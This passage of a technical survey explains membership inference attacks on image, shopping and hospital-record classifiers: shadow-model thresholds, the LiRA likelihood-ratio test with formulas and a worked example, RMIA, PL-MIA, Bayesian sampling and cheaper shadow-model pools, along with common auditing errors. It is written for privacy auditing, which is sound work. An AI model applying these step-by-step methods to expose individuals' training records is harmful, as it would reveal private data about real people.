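Choosing the threshold is difficult without labelled examples. Salem and colleagues generate random inputs, such as images with random pixels or shopping records filled in by coin flips, and treat them as non-members. They query the target with 1,000 of these inputs and note the highest probability in each output. A threshold that only 10% of these probabilities exceed worked well on most of their datasets. No fixed value, such as 0.5, worked on all of them.

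The highest probability separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets. Salem and colleagues describe the attack as only slightly worse than their shadow-model attacks, which looks too generous for some targets. Jebreel and colleagues estimate from the published results that the attack wrongly flagged about 82% of non-members as members on the 100-class shopping data. On CIFAR-10 it flagged about 10% of non-members but found only 15% of members.

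Random inputs may explain the attack's poor performance on shopping data. A shopping record generated by coin flips contains about 300 of the 600 products, unlike most real customers' records. If the target is less confident about such records than about real non-members, the threshold ends up too low and almost all real records exceed it. On CIFAR-100, where the attack did well, the target's confidence on random images happened to resemble its confidence on real non-members.

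Despite these faults, the attack is a useful baseline. To justify the computation spent training shadow models, a shadow-model attack has to beat both this baseline and flagging every correct answer. Some don't. On Song and Mittal's hospital model, the neural attack model was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 64.4% for flagging correct answers. Thaker and colleagues found that shadow-model attacks often did worse than a single global threshold when the shadow data lacked the class under test.

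### Common errors

Small mistakes in the procedure can make a target look much leakier or much safer than it is. Most leave a trace that an auditor can look for.

One mistake is to test the attack on records that the shadow models also used. If an auditor includes the target's training and test records in the shadow data and splits them into members and non-members the same way, the attack model trains on the correct answers for the records it will be tested on. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025), a study of models that detect security flaws in software, lists unintended leakage between shadow and target data as a key threat to its validity. An auditor can check for this leakage by removing the test records from the shadow data and repeating the attack. If the attack performs much worse, the earlier result was inflated.

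The attack model's accuracy on its own training rows doesn't indicate how well it will work on the target. A better test is to train one extra shadow model, leave its rows out of the attack training set, and attack it as if it were the target. If the attack works on this extra model but fails on the real target, the shadow models probably don't resemble the target closely enough.

Another common error is to let the "in" and "out" records come from different distributions. If all the members are hospital records from 2020 and all the non-members are from 2024, the attack may detect changes in medical practice instead of membership. In a simulation with 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) found that drawing the non-members from a shifted distribution made the attack look easier than it was. Correcting for the shift brought the results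 back in line with those from unshifted data. An auditor can check for this problem by running the attack on a model trained on neither group. If the attack does better than guessing, it is detecting a difference between the records themselves.

The "in" and "out" groups should also be the same size. With 10,000 members and 2,500 non-members, an attack model that always answers "in" is right 80% of the time. A false-positive rate close to 100% is a sign of this problem. Kvitca and Shafi add that the shadow data should contain the classes in the same proportions as the target's data.

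Errors that understate a leak are easier to miss, because a failed attack looks like evidence of privacy. Song and Mittal re-examined a location model protected by MemGuard, a defense that adds noise to the prediction vector without changing the predicted class. MemGuard's developers had reported an attack accuracy of 50.1%, practically the same as guessing. But assuming that an input was in the training data whenever the model classified it correctly, and wasn't otherwise, was right 68.7% of the time, with or without the defense. If an attack does worse than this simple baseline, the attack is flawed, and its failure is little evidence that the model is private. Eniolade, whose AI agents ran a shadow-model attack as part of a security audit, warns that even a properly executed one may understate the leak.

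Auditors also tend to run the attack only once. Wang and colleagues repeated several attacks on the same target with the same auxiliary data, changing only the random seed. They measured agreement between two runs as the number of members both detected divided by the number either detected. At an FPR of 10%, agreement averaged below 0.4 across the attacks with a random element. Shokri and colleagues' attack was consistently among the least stable. Wang and colleagues attributed this to training each shadow model on a separate slice of the data, although the original experiments allowed the slices to overlap. Counting only the records that every run flagged raised precision considerably for most of the other shadow-model attacks, but not for this one. An auditor who wants to know which people are exposed, and not just how many, can't rely on a single run.

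Finally, it matters how large a share of the available data each training set takes up. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that models trained on random subsets of one fixed pool vary less than models trained on fresh data, because the subsets share so many records. If each training set has N of the pool's N₊ records, the variance caused by the choice of data shrinks by roughly this factor:

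1 − N/N₊

In the shopping experiment, each shadow model was trained on 10,000 of at most 177,324 records, so the variance shrinks by only about 6%. But researchers often train each model on half of the pool, which halves the variance and makes members and non-members look more distinct than they are. Jälkö and colleagues demonstrated this problem for attacks that compare the target's output on a record with the spread of shadow-model outputs on the same record.

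## Testing one record at a time with the likelihood ratio attack

The attack classifiers described so far apply one rule to all records, or at least to all records of the same class, even though some records are much easier to classify than others. Any decent model might give a clear photograph of a ship a probability of about 0.997 on its correct class, whether or not it trained on that photograph. A photograph of a ship in thick fog might get 0.88 from models that never trained on it and 0.997 from models that did. A probability of 0.997 from the target is therefore good evidence of membership for the foggy photograph and almost none for the clear one, but a single classifier has to treat them alike. Some members are so hard to fit that the model is less confident about them than about easy non-members, so any threshold low enough to catch those members also flags the easy non-members.

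Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the loss on individual pictures between models that had trained on them and models that hadn't. Some unusual pictures had a high loss when left out and a very low one when included, while some ordinary pictures kept a fairly high loss even in models that had trained on them. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of membership, but a very high loss still suggests a non-member, so the simple loss-threshold attack could reliably identify only non-members.

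Setting a separate threshold for each class doesn't solve the problem, because records vary within a class too. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, per-class thresholds raised the AUC by 2% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but didn't help find more members at low false-positive rates.

### A threshold for each record

Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, gave each record its own loss threshold. They trained some shadow models with the record (IN models) and some without it (OUT models), then set the threshold about halfway between the two groups' average losses on the record. Watson and colleagues (2021) used only OUT models. They subtracted the average OUT loss from the target model's loss to see whether the target does better on the record than a model normally would without training on it.

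Both methods use only averages. Suppose the target's loss on each of two records is 0.5 below the OUT average. That gap is remarkable for the first record if OUT models nearly always give it the same loss, but it means very little for the second if their losses on it range from 0.1 to 3.

Ye and colleagues used the whole distribution of each record's OUT losses. To wrongly flag 1% of non-members, they set each record's threshold so that 1% of its OUT losses fall below it. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the attacker can't aim for a false-positive rate below one divided by the number of models, which is about 0.4% with 256 models. Long and colleagues tried to reach lower rates by fitting flexible curves to the observed losses, but such curves are unreliable beyond the range of the data.

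Carlini and colleagues developed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) at about the same time as Ye and colleagues developed their method. LiRA fits one bell curve to the IN outputs and another to the OUT outputs, which lets the attacker estimate the probability of rare values with far fewer models.

### From two hypotheses to one number

LiRA treats membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses about the target: either the developer trained it on a dataset that included the record, or on one that didn't. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the test that finds the most members at any given false-positive rate. It compares the following ratio with a threshold:

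Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

Here f is the target model. Q_in is the distribution of models the attacker would get by repeatedly drawing a random training set, adding the record and training a model. Q_out is the same distribution without the record added. The ratio is how much more likely f is if the record was in its training set than if it wasn't.

Nobody can calculate this ratio for a neural network, which may have millions of parameters, and a black-box attacker can't see the parameters anyway. Carlini and colleagues replace the model with one number, the probability p that the model assigns to the record's correct class. The attacker then compares how likely that number is among IN models with how likely it is among OUT models.

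With this simplification, the lemma guarantees the best test only among those that use this one number. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, expect attacks that use the full prediction vector to be generally stronger. The difference may be small, though. According to Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Sablayrolles and colleagues showed that under mild assumptions the best attack depends only on the target's loss, which is the negative logarithm of p.

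Next, the attacker needs a scale on which the outputs roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Probabilities don't, because they bunch up near 0 and 1. Taking the loss instead doesn't help, since the losses of confident models bunch up near 0. LiRA uses the log-odds:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and it separates probabilities near 1 that look almost identical. Carlini and colleagues found that the scaled values were approximately normally distributed for both IN and OUT models.

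A normal distribution has only two parameters, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, so the attacker needs four estimates for each record. The logarithm of the ratio is then:

log Λ = log(σ_out / σ_in) + (φ − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (φ − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²)

The first term is positive if IN models vary less than OUT models. The second term grows as the target's value moves away from the typical value for OUT models, and the third subtracts more as the target's value moves away from the typical value for IN models.

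When p is very close to 1, a computer may round 1 − p to zero, which can ruin the attack. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong classes instead of subtracting p from 1. This is mathematically the same but numerically more stable, though it requires the full prediction vector.

### The algorithm, and one pool for all records

To test one record, the attacker proceeds as follows:

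1. Draw a random training set from the auxiliary data.
2. Train one shadow model on this set with the record added, and another with the record left out.
3. Query both models with the record and store their scaled confidences, one as an IN value and the other as an OUT value.
4. Repeat the first three steps until there are enough values, for example 128 of each kind.
5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the IN values, and do the same for the OUT values.
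6. Query the target with the record and scale its confidence.
7. Calculate the ratio Λ, and flag the record as a member if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Training a separate set of 256 models for each record would be impractical, since testing 50,000 records would take 12.8 million models. Carlini and colleagues instead put all the records into one pool and train 256 models on different halves of it, chosen so that each record has exactly 128 IN models and 128 OUT models. The same 256 models can then be used to test all 50,000 records. One of their CIFAR models took six minutes to train, so training all 256 one at a time would take about 26 hours.

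The warning from Jälkö and colleagues about training on halves of one pool applies here. They show how much it can inflate the results with a formula for the AUC on a single record when the attacker flags high values:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For a record with an IN mean of 6, an OUT mean of 2 and both standard deviations equal to 1.5, the formula gives an AUC of 0.97. If training on half the pool has cut the variance in half, the true standard deviations are about 2.1 and the true AUC is 0.91. Some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which doesn't depend on the pool, so the actual gap between the two AUCs would be somewhat smaller.

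### A worked example

Suppose the target gives the correct class a probability of 0.997 on both ship photographs. The scaled value is log(0.997 / 0.003), or about 5.81. The shadow models' values for the two pictures are invented:

| | Foggy ship (hard) | Clear ship (easy) |
|---|---|---|
| IN mean | 6 | 6 |
| OUT mean | 2 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation, IN and OUT | 1.5 | 1 |
| Height of the IN curve at 5.81 | 0.264 | 0.392 |
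| Height of the OUT curve at 5.81 | 0.0106 | 0.381 |
| Ratio Λ | about 25 | about 1.03 |
| Share of OUT models at 5.81 or above | about 0.006 | about 0.38 |

The target's output is about 25 times as likely if the foggy picture was in the training set as if it was not. If the attacker initially put the probability of membership at 50%, it is now 25/26, or about 96%. For the clear picture, it is about 51%. A single threshold on the target's probability would have classified both pictures the same way.

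The spread of the values can also be evidence. Suppose the means for the clear picture stayed the same, but the standard deviation was only 0.5 for the IN models' values and 1.5 for the OUT models' values. The ratio would rise from 1.03 to about 2.8, because a value so close to 6 would be more typical of IN models than of OUT models.

### Testing without IN models

The full attack is called online because the attacker has to know which record to test before training the IN models. To test a record outside the pool, the attacker has to train new models. Carlini and colleagues therefore offer an offline version, in which the attacker trains only OUT models ahead of time and can then test any number of new records.

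Without IN models there is no ratio to calculate. The offline attack asks how surprising the target's confidence would be if the record were a non-member. Its score is the share of the OUT curve below the target's value:

Λ_offline = 1 − Pr[Z > φ(p)], where Z is normal with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out

In the worked example, the foggy picture scores about 0.994 and the clear one about 0.62. An attacker who flags scores above 0.99 would flag only the foggy picture.

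One advantage of the offline score over the ratio is that a single threshold gives every record the same false-positive rate, provided the OUT values are normally distributed. Flagging scores above 0.99 wrongly flags any non-member 1% of the time, however easy or hard the record is. With a threshold of 10 on Λ, the attacker would wrongly flag the foggy picture in 1.4% of the cases where it was a non-member, but the clear picture in fewer than one in a million. Jälkö and colleagues warn that such uneven rates can distort comparisons of how private different training methods are.

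Using the same false-positive rate for every record also makes the offline attack less efficient. At a rate of 1% for each picture, it would detect the foggy picture about 63% of the time when it was a member, but the clear picture only 3% of the time. The online attack finds more members overall because most of its false positives fall on records where the evidence can be strong.

Carlini and colleagues describe the offline attack as only slightly worse than the online attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline attack found 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10 and 22.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.4% and 27.6% for the online attack. The difference can be much larger at lower FPRs. When Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested both versions at an FPR of 0.01% in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, the online attack found 11.6% of members on CIFAR-100 and the offline attack found 2.7%,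 although the online attack used twice as many models.

An attacker can recover some of the loss by estimating the missing IN curve. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) estimates it from the average behavior of IN models across all records. With 64 shadow models, this method found more members than offline LiRA on 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, by up to 8.3 percentage points at an FPR of 1%. It did worse on both CIFAR-10 models.

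### How many members LiRA finds

In their main comparison, Carlini and colleagues trained each target model on 25,000 images and tested it on those and 25,000 others. They gave every attack that needed shadow models the same 256 and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
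| Attack classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| Threshold per class (Song and Mittal) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% |
| Outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% |
| OUT average (Watson and colleagues) | 1.3% | 5.4% | 59.1% |
| Midpoint of IN and OUT (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% |
| LiRA, online | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA correctly flags about 2,100 of the 25,000 members while wrongly flagging 25 non-members. The attack classifier flags about 75 members with the same number of false positives. Accuracy rises only from 59.6% to 63.8%, so it understates the improvement. By accuracy, the midpoint attack even ranks below the plain loss threshold, which finds no members at this error rate.

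LiRA also found 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100 at an FPR of 0.001%. These figures are less certain because, with 25,000 non-members, that rate allows an average of only 0.25 false positives per target, or two or three over ten runs.

LiRA's advantage was much smaller for a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 1.4% of members, compared with 1.0% for the attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues and 1.1% for the attack by Watson and colleagues.

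To check that their own targets weren't unusually leaky, Carlini and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained and published. LiRA identified about 5% of the members of one of these models, a ResNet-34, at an FPR of 0.1%. But all of these targets made very confident predictions on their training data. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue that this is one reason earlier tests often overstated LiRA's power (discussed in a later section).

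### Which records are exposed

The separation between the IN and OUT curves measures how exposed a record is. Carlini and colleagues calculate it as the distance between the two means divided by the sum of the standard deviations. This gives 1.33 for the foggy ship and 0.25 for the clear one.

They used this measure to test whether unusual records leak more. They added 1,000 pictures from another source to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained shadow models on the mixture. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images had scores close to zero. Pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet scored somewhat higher, and pictures from CIFAR-100 with random labels scored higher still. CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels scored highest.

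The average success rate is therefore a poor measure of any one person's risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues (2024) in which an attack identified 4% of members on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but detected the most vulnerable records 99.9% of the time.

The gap between training and test accuracy is also a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is to membership inference. Carlini and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps, but one was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. More accurate models tended to be more vulnerable.

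### What each part of the attack adds

Carlini and colleagues built the attack up from the loss threshold. The table gives the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1%, and each row adds one component to the row above.

| Components | CIFAR-10, online | CIFAR-10, offline | CIFAR-100, online | CIFAR-100, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + threshold per record | 1.7% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
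| + log-odds scaling | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| + normal curves | 5.6% | 4.7% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| + augmented queries | 8.4% | 7.1% | 27.6% | 22.3% |

Everything depends on treating records individually. Without that, scaling and extra queries together raised the loss threshold's result from zero to only 0.1%.

In the online attack, scaling and normal curves help reliably only when used together. On CIFAR-100, scaling alone cut the share of members found from 7.4% to 2.8%, and adding normal curves then raised it to 24.1%. Fitting normal curves without scaling often made the attack worse too, because the unscaled values aren't bell-shaped. In the offline attack, most of the gain came from scaling, and on CIFAR-10 the normal curves added nothing further.

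Developers often train image models on altered copies of each picture, such as mirror images and slightly shifted versions, so the model may have memorized those too. With augmented queries, the attacker tests the target and the shadow models on the same kinds of copies and combines the evidence, but has to guess which alterations the developer used. Adding just the mirror image raised the result on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 7.5%. Eighteen copies raised it to 8.4%, and using all 162 possible copies raised it no further.

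LiRA combines the copies as if a model's outputs on them varied independently. They probably don't, since a model that is unusually confident about a picture is likely to be confident about its mirror image too. The combined ratio can still rank records well, but an auditor shouldn't read a ratio of 1,000 as odds of 1,000 to 1.

Brännvall's experiments separate the value of knowing a record's average from that of knowing its spread. With 254 shadow models and an FPR of 1%, four scores of increasing detail found these shares of members:

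| Estimated for each record | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Texas hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average over all shadow models | 11.3% | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Separate IN and OUT means | 13.2% | 35.4% | 23.7% |
| Separate means, one shared spread | 14.2% | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Separate means and spreads (LiRA) | 14.3% | 38.5% | 32.6% |

Knowing how much a record's outputs typically vary helped most on the hospital data, while knowing the IN and OUT spreads separately hardly helped anywhere. This is a little surprising, because *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) traces LiRA's advantage over the loss threshold to the ratio of those two spreads. But that analysis concerns Gaussian process regression, a simpler kind of model whose behavior can be worked out exactly. The ratio evidently mattered much less in Brännvall's classifiers.

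### When the bell curve doesn't fit

Brännvall checked the normality assumption for 1,000 records per dataset and model, using about 128 IN and 128 OUT values for each record. If the values were normal, the statistical test would reject about 5% of records by chance.

| Data and type of model | IN values rejected | OUT values rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 6% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 7% | 8% |
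| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74% | 11% |
| CINIC-10, WideResNet | 57% | 67% |
| Location check-ins, 3-layer network | 85% | 13% |
| Texas hospital stays, 3-layer network | 17% | 14% |

The fit depends on both the data and the model, as the two CIFAR-100 rows show. An auditor can't assume that scaling will produce bell curves just because it did on CIFAR-10.

A poor fit doesn't necessarily ruin the attack. On six combinations of data and model, including the badly fitting CINIC-10 one, Brännvall also tried three other families of distributions, applied to the unscaled probability or the loss. None found more members than normal curves on the log-odds. Brännvall attributes this to the target's value usually falling in the middle of the distribution, where the normal curve is accurate. This explanation is less reassuring at very low false-positive rates, because the non-members that cause false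 positives have extreme values. It probably helps that the OUT values, which determine the false positives, were closer to normal than the IN values in the worst cases other than CINIC-10.

Niu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into thirds by how well normal curves fitted them, then ran their own attack, which uses the same ratio as LiRA, on each third. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 9.6% of members in the best-fitting third and 7.5% in the worst. The images in the worst third may also differ in other ways that make them harder to attack, so the poor fit may not explain the whole drop.

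The normality assumption seems to matter more for models trained on graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another. Lassila and colleagues found that using many shadow models improved LiRA greatly on some graph datasets, especially Cora and Citeseer, but only modestly on others, including Flickr and Pubmed. They attribute the difference to how well the assumption holds.

### Whether newer attacks beat LiRA

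Rita and colleagues still described LiRA in September 2026 as the main benchmark for new attacks. Its best-known rival is RMIA, by Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024). RMIA divides the target's probability on the record by the average probability from the shadow models, then compares the result with the same ratio for random records from the population. Lassila and colleagues proved that at one common setting, the comparison with other records doesn't change the ranking, so RMIA amounts to the single-average score in Brännvall's table. With 254 shadow models and an FPR of 1%, LiRA found more members than RMIA on all 12 of Brännvall's combinations of data and model. With only a few shadow models, RMIA often does better, because LiRA needs enough of them to estimate the spread of each record's scores.

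Brännvall's attack, BaVarIA, estimates the spread more carefully when there are few shadow models. As the number grows, its scores approach LiRA's and it loses its advantage. Some other recent attacks, such as IMIA (2025), change how the attacker trains the shadow models but keep a score like LiRA's.

Niu and colleagues do report better results with plenty of models. Their attack, PL-MIA, calculates LiRA's ratio for the record and for a set of non-members. It turns each comparison between the record and a non-member into a measure of how surprising the difference is, and then averages these measures in a way that gives the most weight to the strongest. With 254 shadow models and an FPR of 0.01%, the online attacks found these shares of members:

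| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 3.3% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| RMIA | 4.4% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| PL-MIA | 4.5% | 16.8% | 7.1% |

RMIA also beat LiRA in Niu and colleagues' tests, whereas LiRA beat RMIA in Brännvall's at an FPR of 1%. The ranking may depend on the FPR, or on the fact that Niu and colleagues trained their targets without altered copies of the images. The AUCs of LiRA and PL-MIA differed by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

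PL-MIA's improvement over LiRA is hard to explain. If the attacker compares every record with the same non-members, a record with a higher LiRA ratio always gets a higher PL-MIA score, so the two attacks rank all records in the same order and find the same members at any given false-positive rate. Niu and colleagues make this point in a proof about a simpler version of their attack, yet in their experiments that version found 3.3% of CIFAR-10 members with no false positives, against 2.0% for LiRA. Some other difference in how they implemented the attacks may explain the gain. Until someone identifies it, an auditor with a few hundred shadow models could run both attacks, since both use the same models and PL-MIA adds only some extra queries.

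## How many shadow models are needed, and how to train fewer

The number of shadow models an attack needs depends on what it learns from them. Salem and colleagues found that ten shadow models worked no better than one for their attack, while attackers who use LiRA often train 256.

Salem and colleagues' attack learns one rule for all records, and a single shadow model supplies thousands of labelled outputs to learn it from. More outputs of the same kind barely change the rule. LiRA estimates which outputs are normal for each record separately, and each shadow model supplies only one output per record. Four models therefore give the attacker four outputs per record, however large the dataset is. If the attacker also tests altered copies of a record, each model supplies a few outputs for it, but these are closely related.

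The number of shadow models needed also depends on how the attack's success is measured. Salem and colleagues judged their attack by its average performance over all records. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024) tested their attack, RMIA, on CIFAR-100 with 1 and with 127 OUT models. The AUC rose only from 0.87 to 0.91, but the share of members found at an FPR of 0.01% rose from 2.1% to 11.5%. Judging by the AUC alone might therefore understate the benefit of training the extra 126 models.

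Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?*, give figures for LiRA and RMIA with different numbers of OUT models. These are the shares of members found on CIFAR-100:

| OUT models | LiRA, 0.1% FPR | RMIA, 0.1% FPR | LiRA, 1% FPR | RMIA, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 16.0% |
| 8 | 6.2% | 4.5% | 23.2% | 16.9% |
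| 64 | 13.2% | 14.5% | 43.3% | 36.1% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 40 times as many members with 64 models as with two. RMIA found four times as many.

### Why a shared spread helps when models are few

LiRA estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each record. A small sample gives poor estimates of both, but errors in the standard deviation are especially harmful at low false-positive rates. If the values are normally distributed, the typical relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n values is about:

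1 / √(2(n − 1))

That is 6% with 128 models, 9% with 64, 27% with 8 and 41% with 4.

The OUT values for the foggy ship from the previous section have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose the target never trained on this picture and gives it a scaled confidence of 4. About 9% of OUT models would score that high, so the value is unremarkable. But if the attacker has only four OUT models and their values happen to lie close together, the estimated standard deviation might be 0.75. The attacker would then estimate that only 0.4% of OUT models score that high.

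With four models, the estimated spread is half the true value or less for about one record in seven, or about 3,500 of 25,000 non-members. An FPR of 0.1% allows only 25 false positives. Underestimating the spread can make a non-member look like an outlier, and to keep such records below the threshold, the attacker has to raise it so far that it excludes most members too.

With only a few shadow models, the attacker can assume that all records have the same spread. The attacker subtracts each record's mean from its values, pools all the differences and calculates a single standard deviation from them. An online attacker does this once for the IN values and once for the OUT values. Four models and 50,000 records give 200,000 differences, so a chance cluster in one record's values barely changes the result.

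Some records do vary more than others, but assuming that they all share the same spread did little harm in Brännvall's tests, even with 254 shadow models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues cite experiments by Carlini and colleagues in which the shared spread worked better with fewer than 64 models.

### What 256 models cost

Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR model in six minutes. At that rate, 256 shadow models take about 26 hours to train, 64 take 6.4 hours, and ten take one hour. An online attacker who later receives a new batch of records can reuse the old models as OUT models but must train 128 new IN models, which takes another 12.8 hours.

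Six minutes per model is at the low end. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues needed 142 hours on one A100 graphics processor to run LiRA with 256 models on CIFAR-10, or about 33 minutes per model. Liu and colleagues' models for ImageNet took 585 minutes each, so training 256 of them would take 104 days on one processor. For large language models, which a later section covers, training even one shadow model can take a lot of computation.

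The compute needed to train many shadow models has also distorted comparisons between attacks. Du, Chen and colleagues point out that later papers often compare their methods with a reduced version of LiRA that uses 64 or 128 models, which makes the new methods look better than they are.

### RMIA: one average per record

RMIA divides the target model's probability on a record by the shadow models' average, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much the record's probability varies across shadow models. Training on a record usually raises its probability, so an average over OUT models alone is too low. The offline version scales this average up to approximate the average over a mix of IN and OUT models.

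The final score is the share of other population records whose ratios are smaller than the tested record's by a chosen factor. The extra records require queries but no training, and the attacker doesn't need very many. In a CIFAR-10 test by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, 2,500 population records gave almost the same AUC as 25,000.

With four OUT models on CIFAR-100, RMIA found 7.1% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. Offline LiRA found 2.3% with the same number of models, and online LiRA found 3.6%. With 254 models, the online versions of RMIA and LiRA were nearly tied, at 11.4% and 10.9%. RMIA is therefore better mainly when there are few models, and the table above suggests that this may mean fewer than eight. In that test, LiRA was already ahead of RMIA with four models at an FPR of 1% and with eight at 0.1%.

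### Bayesian sampling: many versions of one model

Liu and colleagues get a distribution of outputs from a single shadow model. A trained network has one set of parameters, also called weights, but many similar sets would fit the training data almost as well. A method called the Laplace approximation describes these alternatives with a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly raises the loss, and narrow where the loss rises quickly. The attack, BMIA, works as follows:

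1. Train one OUT model in the usual way.
2. Fit the distribution to the weights of its last layer.
3. Draw many sets of weights from the distribution, and calculate the record's score with each.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the target's score is unusually high compared with these scores.

Only the first step involves training. Liu and colleagues also derive a formula for what the draws can achieve. If the record is a non-member, the difference between the target's score and the average score from the shadow models has this variance:

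(1 + 1/K) σ²_inter + (1 + 1/(KM)) σ²_intra

K is the number of shadow models and M is the number of draws from each. σ²_inter is the variance between models trained on different data, and σ²_intra is the variance between plausible sets of weights for the same data.

Suppose both variances are 1. With one ordinary shadow model and no extra draws, the total is 4. Many draws from that model reduce it to about 3. With 64 ordinary models it is 2.03, close to the minimum of 2, which comes from the target itself. In this example, Bayesian sampling achieves only half of the possible reduction because all the draws are based on the same training data.

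The formula also helps explain why LiRA needs so many models. Going from 8 ordinary models to 64 reduces the variance by only 10%, from 2.25 to 2.03, yet LiRA found twice as many members with 64 at an FPR of 0.1%. Much of that gain probably comes from better estimates of each record's spread, since a more accurate average can hardly account for it.

On CIFAR-100, BMIA with one shadow model found 13.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, about the same as LiRA with 64. Training the one model took 26 minutes, compared with about 28 hours for the 64. LiRA did better there at an FPR of 1%, finding 43.3% of members to BMIA's 35.8%. It also did better on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, finding 4.1% to BMIA's 2.8%. A version of BMIA with 64 models did slightly better than LiRA on both datasets.

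The attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker samples the weights. On CIFAR-10, replacing the Laplace approximation with dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, cut the share of members found from 2.8% to 1.5%. The worst of the five alternatives found 0.1%, no better than guessing.

The test's p-values are also unreliable as false-positive rates. An attacker with one shadow model can't measure how much scores vary between training sets, so the spread of the draws is probably too small. Flagging records with a p-value below 0.001 may therefore wrongly flag more than 0.1% of non-members.

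### SHAPOOL: shadow models with shared parts

In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025) first tried to make extra shadow models by copying each trained one and randomly deleting some of the copy's weights. The copies helped little. Deleting weights in the final layers left the copies too similar to the originals, while deleting them in the image-processing layers could stop the copies behaving like the target. The copies also shared their originals' training data, and a separate test showed that the attack works best when every shadow model has its own training set.

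This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' success with many versions of one model. They sampled versions according to the uncertainty left by training, whereas deleting weights at random damages the model. Bai and colleagues also started with several shadow models, and the formula above implies that extra versions of each remove less variance in that case.

SHAPOOL trains many overlapping shadow models at once using a mixture of experts, a network whose layers each contain several interchangeable parts called experts. Choosing one expert in each layer gives a pathway that works as a complete model. A network with four layers of four experts has 4⁴ = 256 pathways. Each expert belongs to 64 of them, so training one pathway also partly trains many others.

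An ordinary mixture of experts learns to send each input to the experts that handle it best. That would be useless here, because the attacker needs to see how different models treat the same record. SHAPOOL therefore makes three changes:

- It assigns each training record to randomly chosen pathways and keeps the assignment fixed, so the attacker knows which records each pathway trained on.
- It adds penalties to the loss when two pathways give similar outputs or their experts respond in similar ways.
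- It gives the selected pathways some extra training on about 10% of the data, because each has seen less data than an independent model would have.

Bai and colleagues compared 128 independent models with four such pools, using 64 pathways from each pool. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, at an FPR of 1%, online LiRA found 53% of members with the pools and 55% with the independent models. Training the pools took 3.9 hours, compared with 30.7 for the independent models. The share of members found dropped more on VGG16, from 36% with the independent models to 31% with the pools. When each approach was limited to one hour of training on the ResNet-18, the attack found 42% of members with one pool and 34% with four independent models.

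The pathways are not as good as the same number of independent models. Taking more than 32 pathways from one pool added little, but training more pools continued to help. The attacker also has to rebuild the target's architecture as a mixture of experts and needs plenty of auxiliary data to train all the parts.

### Proxy and cascading attacks: evidence from other records

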